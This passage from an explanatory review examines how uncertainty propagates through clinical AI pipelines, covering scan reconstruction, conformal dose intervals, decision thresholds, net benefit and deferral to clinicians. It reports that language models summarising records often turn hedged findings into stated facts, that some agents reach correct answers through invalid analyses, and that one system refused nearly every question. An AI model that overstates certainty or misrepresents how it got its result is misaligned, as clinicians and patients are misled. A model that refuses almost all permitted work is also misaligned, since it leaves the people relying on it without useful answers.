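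Even 10.6 poorly describes the patient with a 55% chance of needing a change. Her average change is 11 points, but nearly all patients like her need either no change or one of roughly 20 points. The dose model's 80% interval, assuming a bell curve, runs from 13.6 to 26.4 points. It contains the right answer 79% of the time for the patient at 99%, but only 44% of the time for the patient at 55%. A clinician would learn more from a display that gives two separate estimates: a 45% chance that no change is needed, and a change of about 14 to 26 points if one is.

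### Tracing the uncertainty in a scan

An MRI scanner records raw signals from which software reconstructs an image. Recording fewer signals shortens the scan, but the software must then estimate more of the image. Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023), in *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, traced how much this estimation contributes to the uncertainty of a final measurement. They simulated faster scanning using 818 brain scans, a fifth of them for testing.

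Their reconstruction model outputs an average and a variance for every pixel. They used these to draw 256 possible images of each brain, then ran every image through a network that estimates brain volume and the variance of its own estimate. The variance of the 256 volume estimates measures the uncertainty from the reconstruction, and the average of the 256 reported variances measures the uncertainty the volume model adds. The total variance is the sum of the two, by the same law as in the dosing example.

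| Scan speed-up | SD from reconstruction | SD from volume model | Total SD | Actual error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 22.0 ml | 59.9 ml | 64.2 ml | 78.9 ml |
| 8× | 24.6 ml | 65.6 ml | 70.4 ml | 83.7 ml |

Because variances add, rather than standard deviations, the reconstruction accounts for only about 12% of the total variance in both rows. A perfect reconstruction would reduce the total standard deviation from 64 ml to about 60 ml, so a developer who wants better volumes should work on the volume model. The share depends on the task. When the network classified knees as left or right, the reconstruction's share of the uncertainty rose from 16% at a fourfold speed-up to 25% at 64-fold.

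The 12% is probably too low. Feiner and colleagues drew the error in each pixel independently, but real reconstruction errors tend to affect whole areas. Independent errors largely cancel out when a network estimates a volume from thousands of pixels. The pipeline was also overconfident, since its actual errors were about a fifth larger than its total uncertainty estimate. That estimate covered only aleatoric uncertainty. The team names calibration as an unsolved problem.

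Fischer, Küstner and Baumgartner (2023) dealt with the pixel problem by generating whole plausible images. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, they made 20 reconstructions of each knee scan and passed them all to a segmentation network, which outlines anatomical structures. Disagreement among the 20 outlines matched the location of actual errors more closely than it did with the ensemble and dropout methods they compared. Theirs was also the only method whose uncertainty rose consistently as scans got faster. With most of the others, uncertainty fell when the speed-up went from fourfold to eightfold, even though the images were made from half as much data.

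The follow-up, *CUTE-MRI* (2025), uses the propagated uncertainty to decide when to stop scanning. As data come in, the software reconstructs several possible images, takes the clinical measurement from each and calibrates the spread of the measurements. The scan ends once the spread falls below a limit the user sets. *Leveraging Uncertainties in Medical Prediction Systems*, the Tübingen thesis that brings this work together, adds separate calibration for subgroups and applies it to dose estimates in radiotherapy.

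### Does passing on the uncertainty improve the diagnosis?

The thesis also reports that propagated uncertainty significantly improves the diagnosis of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In a photograph of the retina, eye specialists look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and at the cup, the hollow in the middle of the disc. The rim between the cup and the edge of the disc gets thinner as glaucoma progresses, but experts often disagree about where the cup ends.

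*Leveraging Probabilistic Segmentation Models for Improved Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Wundram, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that draws up to 100 possible outlines of the optic cup and disc. For each outline, it measures the rim's thickness all the way round and classifies the result as suspicious or not. The share of suspicious results is the final probability. The group used two public collections totalling 2,095 photographs and tested the pipeline on a held-out part of the larger one.

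The pipeline's AUROC rose from 0.857 with a single outline to 0.899 with outlines from ten networks trained from different random starting points. Sensitivity rose from 70% to 82% while specificity fell from 84% to 79%, so the pipeline missed fewer suspect eyes but raised more false alarms.

The improvement depends on what the pipeline measures. The ratio of the cup's area to the disc's, a simpler and more common measure, reached 0.888 with one outline, and none of the five ways of producing many outlines improved on that by more than 0.002. Rim thickness at each point is sensitive to where the outline runs, which is presumably why averaging over many outlines helped. The area ratio is less sensitive and had little to gain. The fair comparison is therefore 0.899 against 0.888, a much smaller gain than the headline one.

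A propagated probability near 50% is also a moderately good sign that specialists would disagree about the patient. The probability's correlation with the share of experts who suspected glaucoma was between 0.59 and 0.65, depending on the method.

### CASCADE and the Parkinson's dose

*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 631 hospital admissions of people with Parkinson's disease at the University of Florida. A classifier predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change, and a dose model predicts the relative change in the total daily dose. Ordinary conformal prediction would put the same margin around every predicted dose, but CASCADE widens or narrows the margin according to how uncertain the classifier was.

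It measures that uncertainty by the width u of the patient's Venn-Abers interval, and compares it with the average width ū among the calibration patients:

scale = 1 + β × (u/ū − 1)

The number β sets how much the margin changes with a patient's uncertainty. At the chosen value of 0.7, a patient with average uncertainty has a scale of 1, one with twice the average has 1.7 and one with half the average has 0.65. The method divides each calibration patient's prediction error by that patient's scale and finds the value that 80% of the results fall at or below. It multiplies this value by a new patient's scale to get the margin on either side of the predicted dose.

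The table divides the test patients into thirds by classifier uncertainty. It also includes a simpler alternative from the same study, which sorts calibration patients into three bins by uncertainty and calculates an ordinary conformal margin for each bin. Each cell gives the average interval length, in the study's units of relative dose change, and the coverage, which has a target of 80%.

| Classifier uncertainty | Standard conformal | CASCADE | Three bins |
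|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.113, 81.1% | 0.069, 69.7% | 0.090, 80.3% |
| Medium | 0.113, 86.5% | 0.100, 82.0% | 0.090, 88.8% |
| High | 0.113, 85.4% | 0.292, 91.7% | 0.181, 92.7% |
| All patients | 0.113, 84.0% | 0.148, 80.1% | 0.118, 86.5% |

Diaz-Rincon and colleagues mainly claim that intervals for patients with confident predictions become 38.9% shorter while overall coverage stays on target. Both parts are true, but these shorter intervals miss the right dose 30% of the time, rather than the stated 20%. The percentages imply about 120 patients in this group, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Overall coverage reaches 80% only because the very long intervals for patients with uncertain predictions make up for these misses. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues accept this trade-off, but it is a poor one for a safety tool because clinicians are most likely to act on a short interval without a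 second look.

The Winkler score, a general measure of interval quality, supports the same conclusion. It adds an interval's length to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower is better. CASCADE scored 0.392 and the standard method 0.282. The three bins did better than CASCADE in every row, with higher coverage throughout and a longer average interval only for the confident patients. For those patients, the bins' intervals were still 20% shorter than the standard method's and met the target.

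The test also left out most of the problem CASCADE is meant to solve. The main results include only patients who truly needed a change, but nobody knows who these patients are when the software makes its prediction. In the dosing example, this restriction would delete the term p(1 − p) × 20², the part of the variance that comes from doubt about the decision. An appendix covers the realistic group, patients for whom the classifier predicted a change. In that group, standard intervals were 0.662 long, nearly six times as long as in the main test, and CASCADE's were 0.684. With β reduced to 0.2, intervals for the most uncertain third were only 1.4 times as long as those for the most confident third, compared with 4.2 times in the main test.

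The formula also does not match the study's motivating example, which contrasts a patient who has a 99% probability of needing a change with another at 55%. A patient at 55% has a narrow Venn-Abers interval if many calibration patients had similar scores, so CASCADE would narrow her dose interval even though it is highly uncertain whether she needs a change.

Two details make the exact figures less reliable. The team seems to have chosen β = 0.7 from the same results it then reported. Also, the method should be identical to the standard one when β = 0, yet the reported length for that setting is 0.128 instead of 0.113. Passing the classifier's uncertainty to the dose model is still a sound idea, and the binned version is the better starting point for trying it.

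### How a guess turns into a fact

Language models pass text to one another, so they convey uncertainty in words such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured how well models preserve these words. The study used 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports containing 9,184 findings with a marked level of certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarised each document for the next clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

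The summaries for clinicians kept between 50% and 55% of the findings. Of those, fewer than half kept their original level of certainty, and 38–42% became plain statements of fact. Only about 2% became more doubtful. Rewriting for patients distorted the findings more. Prompting the models to preserve hedged statements raised the share of findings in clinician summaries that kept their original certainty to 56–63%, but around a quarter still became statements of fact. Gemini could identify the level of certainty in 78% of short extracts when asked directly, so the models can apparently recognise most hedges but drop them anyway.

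The precise shares are open to question because software picked out the findings, with 82% accuracy in a manual check, and about a third of them were firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt that could be lost. Neither problem explains why the errors were so heavily skewed towards certainty.

Suppose that in the invented emergency department, a note says "possible sepsis" for each of the 1,350 flagged patients, a fair description of a 29.6% probability. If a summary changes 40% of these to "sepsis", regardless of which patients have it, 540 patients have sepsis recorded as a fact, and 380 of them do not have it. A model that reads only the summaries cannot distinguish these patients from confirmed cases.

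Clinicians put some of the doubt back when they edit AI drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts of visit notes with the versions clinicians signed, across 62,811 note sections. In the passages clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedging to some, and 3,135 went from some to none. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Some of the added doubt may reflect legal caution rather than a correction of the draft. About 90% of sections had no such rewording, and in an automated chain no clinician edits the text between steps.

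### Ten steps at 95%

If each step in a ten-step chain is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In real chains, the chance can be much higher or much lower.

If ten steps are each 95% accurate and fail independently, about 60% of patients get through the chain without an error. Real chains can do better because hard cases tend to be hard at every step. The share would be 95% if all ten steps failed on the same patients, and 50% if no two steps failed on the same patient. So 60% is close to the worst possible result, as long as each step is still 95% accurate inside the running chain. A later step may also correct an earlier mistake, or the mistake may not affect the final answer.

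Chains can do worse because developers often measure a step's accuracy with correct input. In the chain, the step receives the previous step's output, which may contain errors or omit hedges, and its accuracy may be far below 95%. Steps also differ in accuracy, and one weak step can make the whole chain unreliable. *ClinLens* (2026) tested language-model agents on the analysis of hospital records. Of 1,010 submissions, 89.0% selected the right patients, but only 5.8% also selected the right episodes of care, and none passed every check through to the analysis. The benchmark also found 111 submissions that reached a correct answer through an invalid analysis. A test of final answers alone would have counted these as successes.

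*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends no more than three stages when language models evaluate medical output in sequence, unless developers can justify a longer chain. This limit is a rule of thumb, because it is based on approximate error rates and on error correlations measured on other tasks.

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how errors accumulate by splitting medical exam cases into stages, such as history, examination and laboratory results, and asking models for a suspected diagnosis at each stage. The older reasoning model o3-mini had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.72 when the record of earlier stages contained the correct diagnoses, and 0.10 when it contained the model's own. None of the 275 wrong diagnoses was later corrected.

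Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first stage, where the model has no earlier diagnosis to use. Something else must have differed between the two tests. In a separate experiment on 75 cases, Choi and colleagues replaced the latest earlier diagnosis with a flawed one, and o3-mini's score dropped by at most 0.05. A Qwen model they had trained on correct earlier diagnoses was more fragile. Its score fell to 0.15 when the earlier diagnosis was too vague, but stayed at 0.63 when the diagnosis was unrelated to the case. Training a step only on correct input can evidently make it rely too much on that input.

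*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how much an early diagnosis affects a later one. In the study, 32 models worked through 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and had to request test results before each diagnosis. Of 630 complete runs, 307 began with a correct diagnosis, and 49% of those were also correct in the last round. The other 323 began with a wrong or only partly correct diagnosis, and 34% of those ended up correct. The two percentages would be about the same if the first diagnosis had no connection with the last. The 15-point gap is real but modest, and some of it exists because certain cases are harder in every round.

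Although 51% of correct diagnoses got worse, most of these runs still had the right disease but not the full classification, because the last round required a precise molecular subtype. Models also differed greatly in how many of their early errors they corrected: Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B one of 14. A single figure for how errors accumulate in language models would therefore be of little use to a hospital choosing a model.

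An early guess can do harm by ending the search for evidence. The models obtained 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic findings that determine treatment became available. Models that obtained more of the results were more accurate overall. In other cases, a model receives the evidence but does not revise its guess. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a case in which a model suggested melanoma early on for a patient with a benign nail tumour. The model still favoured melanoma after magnified skin images, an MRI scan and the pathology report had all pointed to a benign growth.

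Errors also become harder to spot as they move along a chain. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this in finance, where the correct numbers are known. One agent extracted figures from company filings. Three others, each seeing only the previous agent's text, then calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it, in that order. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the extracted figures. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72% of them there but only 51% in the final report, because by then a wrong cost had become a growth rate and then a sentence about cost pressure.

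Without any checks, 61% of the planted errors reached the final report. Comparing the numbers with reference values after every step reduced this to 16%. Making the comparison only at the end reduced it to just 58%, partly because no later agent could make corrections. Clinical text rarely comes with reference values, and these percentages may not apply to it. However, a hospital has the original test results and notes, and it can give them to every step of a chain along with the previous step's summary.

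## Turning a probability into a label, an alert or a referral

A chain of models usually ends in a probability, but a clinician has to decide whether to treat the patient, so a person or a program must compare the probability with a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so accuracy figures alone can't determine it.

### Deriving the threshold from the harms

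Suppose a patient has a probability p of sepsis. Treating her needlessly does an amount of harm H, which includes the side effects of antibiotics and staff time that other patients needed. Leaving her untreated if she is septic does an amount of harm M. The expected harm of treating is (1 − p) × H, because treatment is needless only if she doesn't have sepsis. The expected harm of not treating is p × M. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

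p × M > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

t = H / (H + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm of a missed case to the harm of needless treatment. If missing sepsis is nine times as harmful as treating needlessly, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it is 50%. The threshold should be low when a missed diagnosis has severe consequences, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) gives cancer screening as an example.

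Comparing a probability with a threshold works only if the probability is calibrated. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, understated risks, so a surgeon who applied a 10% cut-off to its raw output would in effect be using a 20% threshold. To get a 10% threshold, the surgeon would have to lower the cut-off to 4.7%.

If a doctor has to act now, the best choice at an average risk of 15% is the same whether the plausible range is 13–17% or 2–40%, because the expected harms depend only on the average. The range matters when she can wait, order a test or ask a colleague, because those options are more useful when the risk could turn out to be on the other side of the decision threshold.

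### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how good a model's decisions are at a chosen threshold. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which TP is the number of patients correctly treated, FP the number needlessly treated and N the number of all patients:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

The last factor is the harm ratio H/M that the threshold implies. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one correct treatment. If clinicians in the invented emergency department treated everyone the model flags, the net benefit would be

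400/10,000 − 950/10,000 × 1/9 = 0.029

This is as good as finding 294 septic patients among the 10,000 visits without treating anyone needlessly. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has one of −0.056. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to correctly classifying one more diseased person per 100, with no change among the healthy.

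Net benefit also has a simple link to positive predictive value (PPV), which *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses to make the results easier to explain:

net benefit = share flagged × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

Acting on the alerts is better than treating nobody exactly when their predictive value is above the treatment threshold, and better than treating everybody when the risk among unflagged patients is below it. The invented alerts are therefore better than either alternative at any threshold between 1.2% and 29.6%. If a treatment is justified only above a 40% risk, treating nobody is better than treating everyone with an alert.

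A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, each of which flags a different group of patients. The aortic valve study included such a curve for a model that detects a common heart valve defect on ultrasound. The model had a higher net benefit than treating nobody at every threshold examined, but below about 23% it had a slightly lower net benefit than treating everybody, because the defect was so common among the study's patients. The user still has to choose the threshold, and the curve means little unless someone has worked out the harms and benefits of the action in question.

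### When a label loses information

Suppose the invented model raises an alert when the risk is 10% or more. Of the 1,350 alerts, 250 have a mean risk of 88% and 1,100 have a mean risk of 16%. The first group includes 220 septic patients and the second 180, making up the 400 correct alerts. The screen shows the same alert for all 1,350 patients. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every patient has the mean risk of their group.

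A label that flags patients above 10% is as useful as the percentage if the only decision is whether to start a treatment with a 10% threshold and no more evidence will arrive before that decision. A doctor who saw the percentages would treat the same patients.

The label leaves out information the doctor needs if they use it for a decision with a different threshold. Suppose a more burdensome treatment is justified only when a patient's risk is above 25%. A doctor who knows only that 29.6% of alerts are correct will give it to everyone with an alert, since 29.6% is above the threshold, while a doctor who sees each patient's percentage will give it only to the 250 at high risk.

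| Invented example, threshold 25% | Septic patients treated | Others treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees only the alert | 400 | 950 | 0.008 |
| Doctor sees the percentages | 220 | 30 | 0.021 |

At a treatment threshold of 50%, the label leads to undertreatment instead. The average risk among patients with an alert is below 50%, so a doctor who sees only the alerts treats nobody and misses all 220 septic patients in the high-risk group.

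Further evidence causes problems even when the cut-off is right. If a blood test gives a reassuring result in 18% of septic patients and 90% of others, regardless of the model's estimate, that result divides the odds of sepsis by five.

| Invented example | Risk before the test | Risk after a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 high-risk alerts | 88% | 59% |
| 1,100 lower-risk alerts | 16% | 4% |
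| All alerts, percentages hidden | 30% | 8% |

A doctor who sees only the label reasons correctly from it when she estimates an 8% probability of sepsis, which is below the 10% threshold, and stops treatment for everyone with a reassuring result. About 67 of these patients come from the high-risk group, and about 40 of the 67 have sepsis.

Emergency doctors nearly always get further evidence after an alert, because they examine the patient and order tests. *CURE-AI* criticises current tools for showing static probabilities, intervals and heatmaps while new information keeps entering the record. Doctors can update an outdated probability, but a label gives them no specific value to start from.

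Using more categories reduces the loss of information. Two alert levels would restore all of it in this simplified example, and Duke's Sepsis Watch already uses coloured cards to separate levels of risk. The loss depends on how much risk varies among patients who receive the same label.

### What deployed tools display

*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the University of Liverpool, reviews 130 papers on tools built from data. It counts a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had validated it in practice or its developers had made it publicly available. The last criterion includes online calculators that may never have influenced a treatment.

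Of the 130 tools, 96 displayed a number, usually a probability, and 64 displayed a category, usually a level of risk; 33 displayed both. Ninety tools expressed uncertainty, but 68 of them did so only as a plain probability such as "70%". A few added a confidence interval. Others used a phrase such as "10 out of 100 people", a grid of small figures or a colour scale.

Even a plain probability can be unclear. One tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, can display "30.9%" beside "low risk". Gray and colleagues point out that the percentage could mean that 31% of similar people have the disorder, that the patient has it on 31% of nights or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. Calling 30.9% "low" also makes little sense without reference to a decision.

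Only 35 of the papers explained how the tool turned numbers into categories. Seventeen of those used an arbitrary cut-off, and 11 chose one by optimising a statistic. One tool labelled risks below 50% "low", those from 50% to 75% "medium" and those above 75% "high". If clinicians take "low" to mean that they needn't act, the 50% cut-off implies that missing a case is no worse than treating someone needlessly, which few doctors would accept for a serious disease.

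Choosing a cut-off by optimising a statistic can be just as arbitrary, because the statistic implies a harm ratio that nobody chose. Youden's index, which some of the developers used, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a calibrated model, it is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate. In the invented department, the base rate is 5%, so this cut-off implies that missing sepsis is 19 times as harmful as treating needlessly. In a department where 16.6% of patients have sepsis, the same method implies a ratio of about five, although the harms are the same.

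Gray and colleagues would prefer developers to combine the probability with an explicit statement of costs, but concede that these costs are hard to estimate. That difficulty doesn't justify skipping the step, because every cut-off implies some ratio of costs, and clinicians can dispute an estimate only if someone has written it down.

The review found even less evidence about uncertain outputs. Only one of the 130 papers tested how an explicit "unsure" output affected decisions, by checking whether it reduced missed cases. The search ended in March 2024, so it predates most tools based on large language models.

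### Showing ranks instead of probabilities

Aletheia is a language-model system that runs on an ordinary laptop and suggests possible diagnoses in sub-Saharan African clinics with no internet connection. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) report an expected calibration error of 0.275, with the worst calibration for the most critical conditions. Because users would take a printed probability at face value, the interface ranks the diagnoses and gives each a severity label and a bar proportional to the model's estimate.

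Withholding a probability that may be wrong by 27 percentage points is sensible, and the team had no real patient outcomes with which to correct it. However, the bars still partly reveal the probabilities, since a user can see that one bar is three times as long as another. The ranks omit information that clinicians need. Estimates of 90%, 6% and 4% produce the same ranking as 36%, 33% and 31%, but a patient with the second set of estimates needs more tests far more urgently. Clinicians also cannot compare a rank with a treatment threshold. Cerebral malaria ranked third may warrant immediate treatment at a probability of 10%, and the severity label is the only indication of this.

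It is also unclear how reliably Aletheia ranks diagnoses. It placed the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and in the top three in all ten (95% confidence interval for the top-three rate, 72% to 100%). The test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. As another safeguard, Aletheia names a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered test results.

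### When the software passes the case on

A tool that is unsure can also defer, which means passing the case to a human instead of advising. The harms that set the treatment threshold also determine when this is worthwhile. Let c be the total cost of a review, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any mistakes the reviewer makes. Deferral is the best option when c is smaller than both p × M and (1 − p) × H, which happens when

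c/M < p < 1 − c/H

This range, called the reject zone, runs from 5.6% to 50% when M = 9, H = 1 and c = 0.5. In the invented department, clinicians would treat the 250 patients with a risk of 88% straight away and review the 1,100 with a risk of 16%. The unflagged patients, whose average risk is 1.2%, would get no review. If c were 0.9 or more, the zone would disappear and the software should never defer.

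The zone is lopsided around the 10% threshold because the harms are unequal. Many deferral methods don't account for this and use the model's confidence in its most likely answer. They would label a patient with a 12% risk of sepsis "no sepsis" with 88% confidence, even though her risk is above the treatment threshold. A patient with an 88% risk would get the same confidence score.

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a deferral method reduces errors among the cases the model still answers. The analyst ranks cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. This share is called coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal set. If confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases. The area under the curve summarises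 the method's performance in one number, and lower is better.

The curve treats the human as a fixed fallback, although a case that is difficult for the model may be easy for a clinician, or the reverse. CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google published in 2023, accounts for this by learning from past cases in which the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are all known. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician in the ranges where the clinician is more likely to be right. On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual readers without missing more cancers. However, the clinicians in those records were doing their normal work, and they might perform differently if they received only the cases CoDoC deferred to them.

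### Answering less often

*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) added deferral to small medical language models without retraining them. It averages 15 runs with Monte Carlo dropout, recalibrates the result and defers whenever the answer probabilities are too evenly spread. The tests used multiple-choice exam questions. The first three rows below use Indian entrance exam questions like those the model trained on, and the last three use US licensing questions, which were new to it.

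| Model | Method | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, familiar exam | None | 54.1% | 57.1% | 0.376 |
| | Temperature scaling only | 21.7% | 72.1% | 0.375 |
| | MedBayes-Lite | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.392 |
| BioBERT, new exam | None | 48.6% | 28.8% | 0.724 |
| | Temperature scaling only | 3.4% | 18.2% | 0.726 |
| | MedBayes-Lite | 0.2% | 14.3% | 0.720 |

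PubMedBERT's accuracy rose by 25 points, but the area under the curve did not improve, so the method was no better at identifying wrong answers. With a stricter cut-off, the original model could have answered the same 10% of questions with similar accuracy. The advantage of calibration here is that a fixed cut-off becomes appropriately strict without manual tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also report that harmful errors nearly disappeared. They define these as wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence to questions on high-severity topics. On the new exam, BioBERT's rate fell from 21.7% to zero because the model answered only about two questions in a thousand, most of them wrongly. Refusing is the right behaviour for a model whose accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but a hospital would have no use for a model that refuses almost every question. A harmful-error rate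 therefore means little without the share of questions answered. The researchers report both and openly acknowledge the trade-off.

A bare refusal also doesn't tell the clinician what to do next. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SGC-RML*, built a system for assessing Parkinson's disease that picks one of four actions, depending on the source of any problem. If the data are poor or incomplete, it prompts for a new recording. If the data are good but unlike the training data, it refers the patient to a specialist. If the input looks normal but the prediction is uncertain, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts. The table gives results for 419 people who wore smartwatches while performing movement tasks. The model had to distinguish Parkinson's disease, other movement disorders and good health.

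| Action | Share of people | Accuracy of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| Abstain | 8.4% | 68.6% |
| Record again | 15.5% | 60.0% |
| Refer | 14.3% | 53.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70.4% |

The system set aside people whom the model was more likely to misclassify, but no better than a single score would, since Wei and colleagues note that its result lies on the ordinary risk-coverage curve. The benefit of having four actions is that a poor recording would be repeated instead of taking up a specialist's time. This is untested, because the study used old data and nobody made the new recordings. The cut-offs are also fixed percentiles. For example, the system sends people for a new recording if their data quality is below the validation group's 20th percentile. This controls the workload, but it would flag about the same share of people even if nearly all the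 recordings were good.

### Confident errors

Deferral can correct errors only in the cases it sends for review. In the Parkinson's study, the model misclassified about 124 of the 419 people, and the system accepted about 59 of those wrong predictions. In the invented department, even a perfect reviewer of the 1,100 deferred patients would not see the 100 septic patients the model failed to flag, or the 30 patients without sepsis in the high-risk group. Finding those 100 would require reviewing all 8,650 unflagged visits.

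Models handle some inputs badly without any drop in confidence. When Hossain and colleagues added irrelevant details to exam questions, their system's average confidence fell by 0.051. When they corrupted numbers such as vital signs, it changed by only 0.001. A filter based on confidence could therefore miss a mistyped potassium level.

One response is to use a separate score for how far a patient's data lie from the training data, and to refer patients with unfamiliar data even when the model is confident. In the Parkinson's study, the model was least accurate for the people the system referred, which suggests that the approach helps. However, the settings for the smartwatch data also list an uncertainty cut-off for referrals, so it isn't clear how much of this result came from the unfamiliarity score. Such a score also can't catch errors on patients whose data resemble the training data.

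Developers can also make a system defer on certain requests, however confident the model is. Aletheia screens the clinician's text before the model runs and refuses questions about drug doses, where a wrong number could do the most harm. It refuses only if the text contains both a request and a hazard, so it doesn't block a history that merely mentions a drug. It handled all 21 test inputs correctly, refusing nine and passing 12. Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a rule in ordinary code is easier to test than an instruction in a prompt, and that it still works after someone replaces the model. A range check on laboratory values would have the same advantages.

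### Harder cases and limited time

Deferred cases are often hard for people too. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* tested a model that supports decisions about brain tumour surgery. The cases in which the model was least confident and wrong were about as difficult for the human rater as for the model. In a later test on ten patients, the human alone averaged 53% accuracy and the model 73%. Ten patients are too few to show which is more accurate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the human will get a deferred case right.

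The assumption can greatly change the expected gain. Suppose clinicians took over the 38% of people whom the Parkinson's system set aside. If they were right 85% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%. If they were right only 65% of the time on these difficult cases, overall accuracy would rise to less than 73%. A hospital should therefore measure its clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases, because their average accuracy over all patients will probably be higher.

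Reviewers also have limited time. At ten minutes each, the 1,100 reviews in this invented example would take about 183 hours. If staff can manage only 600, leaving the other 500 patients untreated in a queue is in practice a decision not to treat them, and about 82 of them have sepsis. Treating all 500 is the better default because their risk is above the 10% threshold.

A capacity-aware threshold adjusts the reject zone to the time available. A review prevents the most expected harm when the patient's risk is at the treatment threshold, and less the further the risk is from it. Staff should therefore review the patients closest to the threshold first, so that the zone shrinks from both ends when time is short. Raising c, the penalty assigned to each review, has this effect. If c rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on a busy night, the zone narrows from 5.6–50% to 8.3–25%. Duke's limit of four high-risk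 alerts an hour for each nurse is a simple version of the same idea. The drawback is that two patients with the same risk may get different care depending on how busy the department is, and a hospital should at least decide openly whether to accept this.

### Hiding uncertain predictions

A hospital that can't carry out more reviews might hide unreliable predictions and leave clinicians to decide as they would without the tool. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate auditor model selected which predictions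 to hide.

The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but their reactions to the model were simulated. In the simulation, they accepted every warning about patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and 20% of warnings about other patients. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table gives the AUROC when the auditor hid predictions it flagged as likely to be uncertain.

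| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Uncertain ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.916 |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the model and did harm when they were worse. At triage, it removed nearly all of the model's benefit, partly because the auditor learned to treat roughly the more uncertain half of predictions as unreliable, whether or not a clinician would have done better. An auditor that flagged likely errors instead kept a little more of the benefit, with values of 0.784 and 0.811. At discharge, hiding predictions prevented most of the damage from a weaker model, but the result was better than the clinicians'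 own decisions only in Nashville. The clinicians' discharge figures are surprisingly high for a yes-or-no decision about who will return within a month, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

Hiding predictions could also be unfair. If a model is less certain about a minority group, an auditor will hide more of that group's predictions, and the group will benefit less from the tool. But the hidden predictions may be the ones that would have harmed the group. Brown and colleagues measured fairness by how much the rates of correct and false warnings differed between groups defined by race, age and sex. When the model was better than the clinicians, hiding some of its predictions was at least as fair as leaving the clinicians on their own. When the clinicians were better, leaving them on their own was either fairer or not significantly different. Of the three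 auditors tested, the uncertainty-based one was the fairest in four of eight comparisons, though significantly so in only two. The feared unfairness did not appear, but the study did not test a model deliberately biased against one group.

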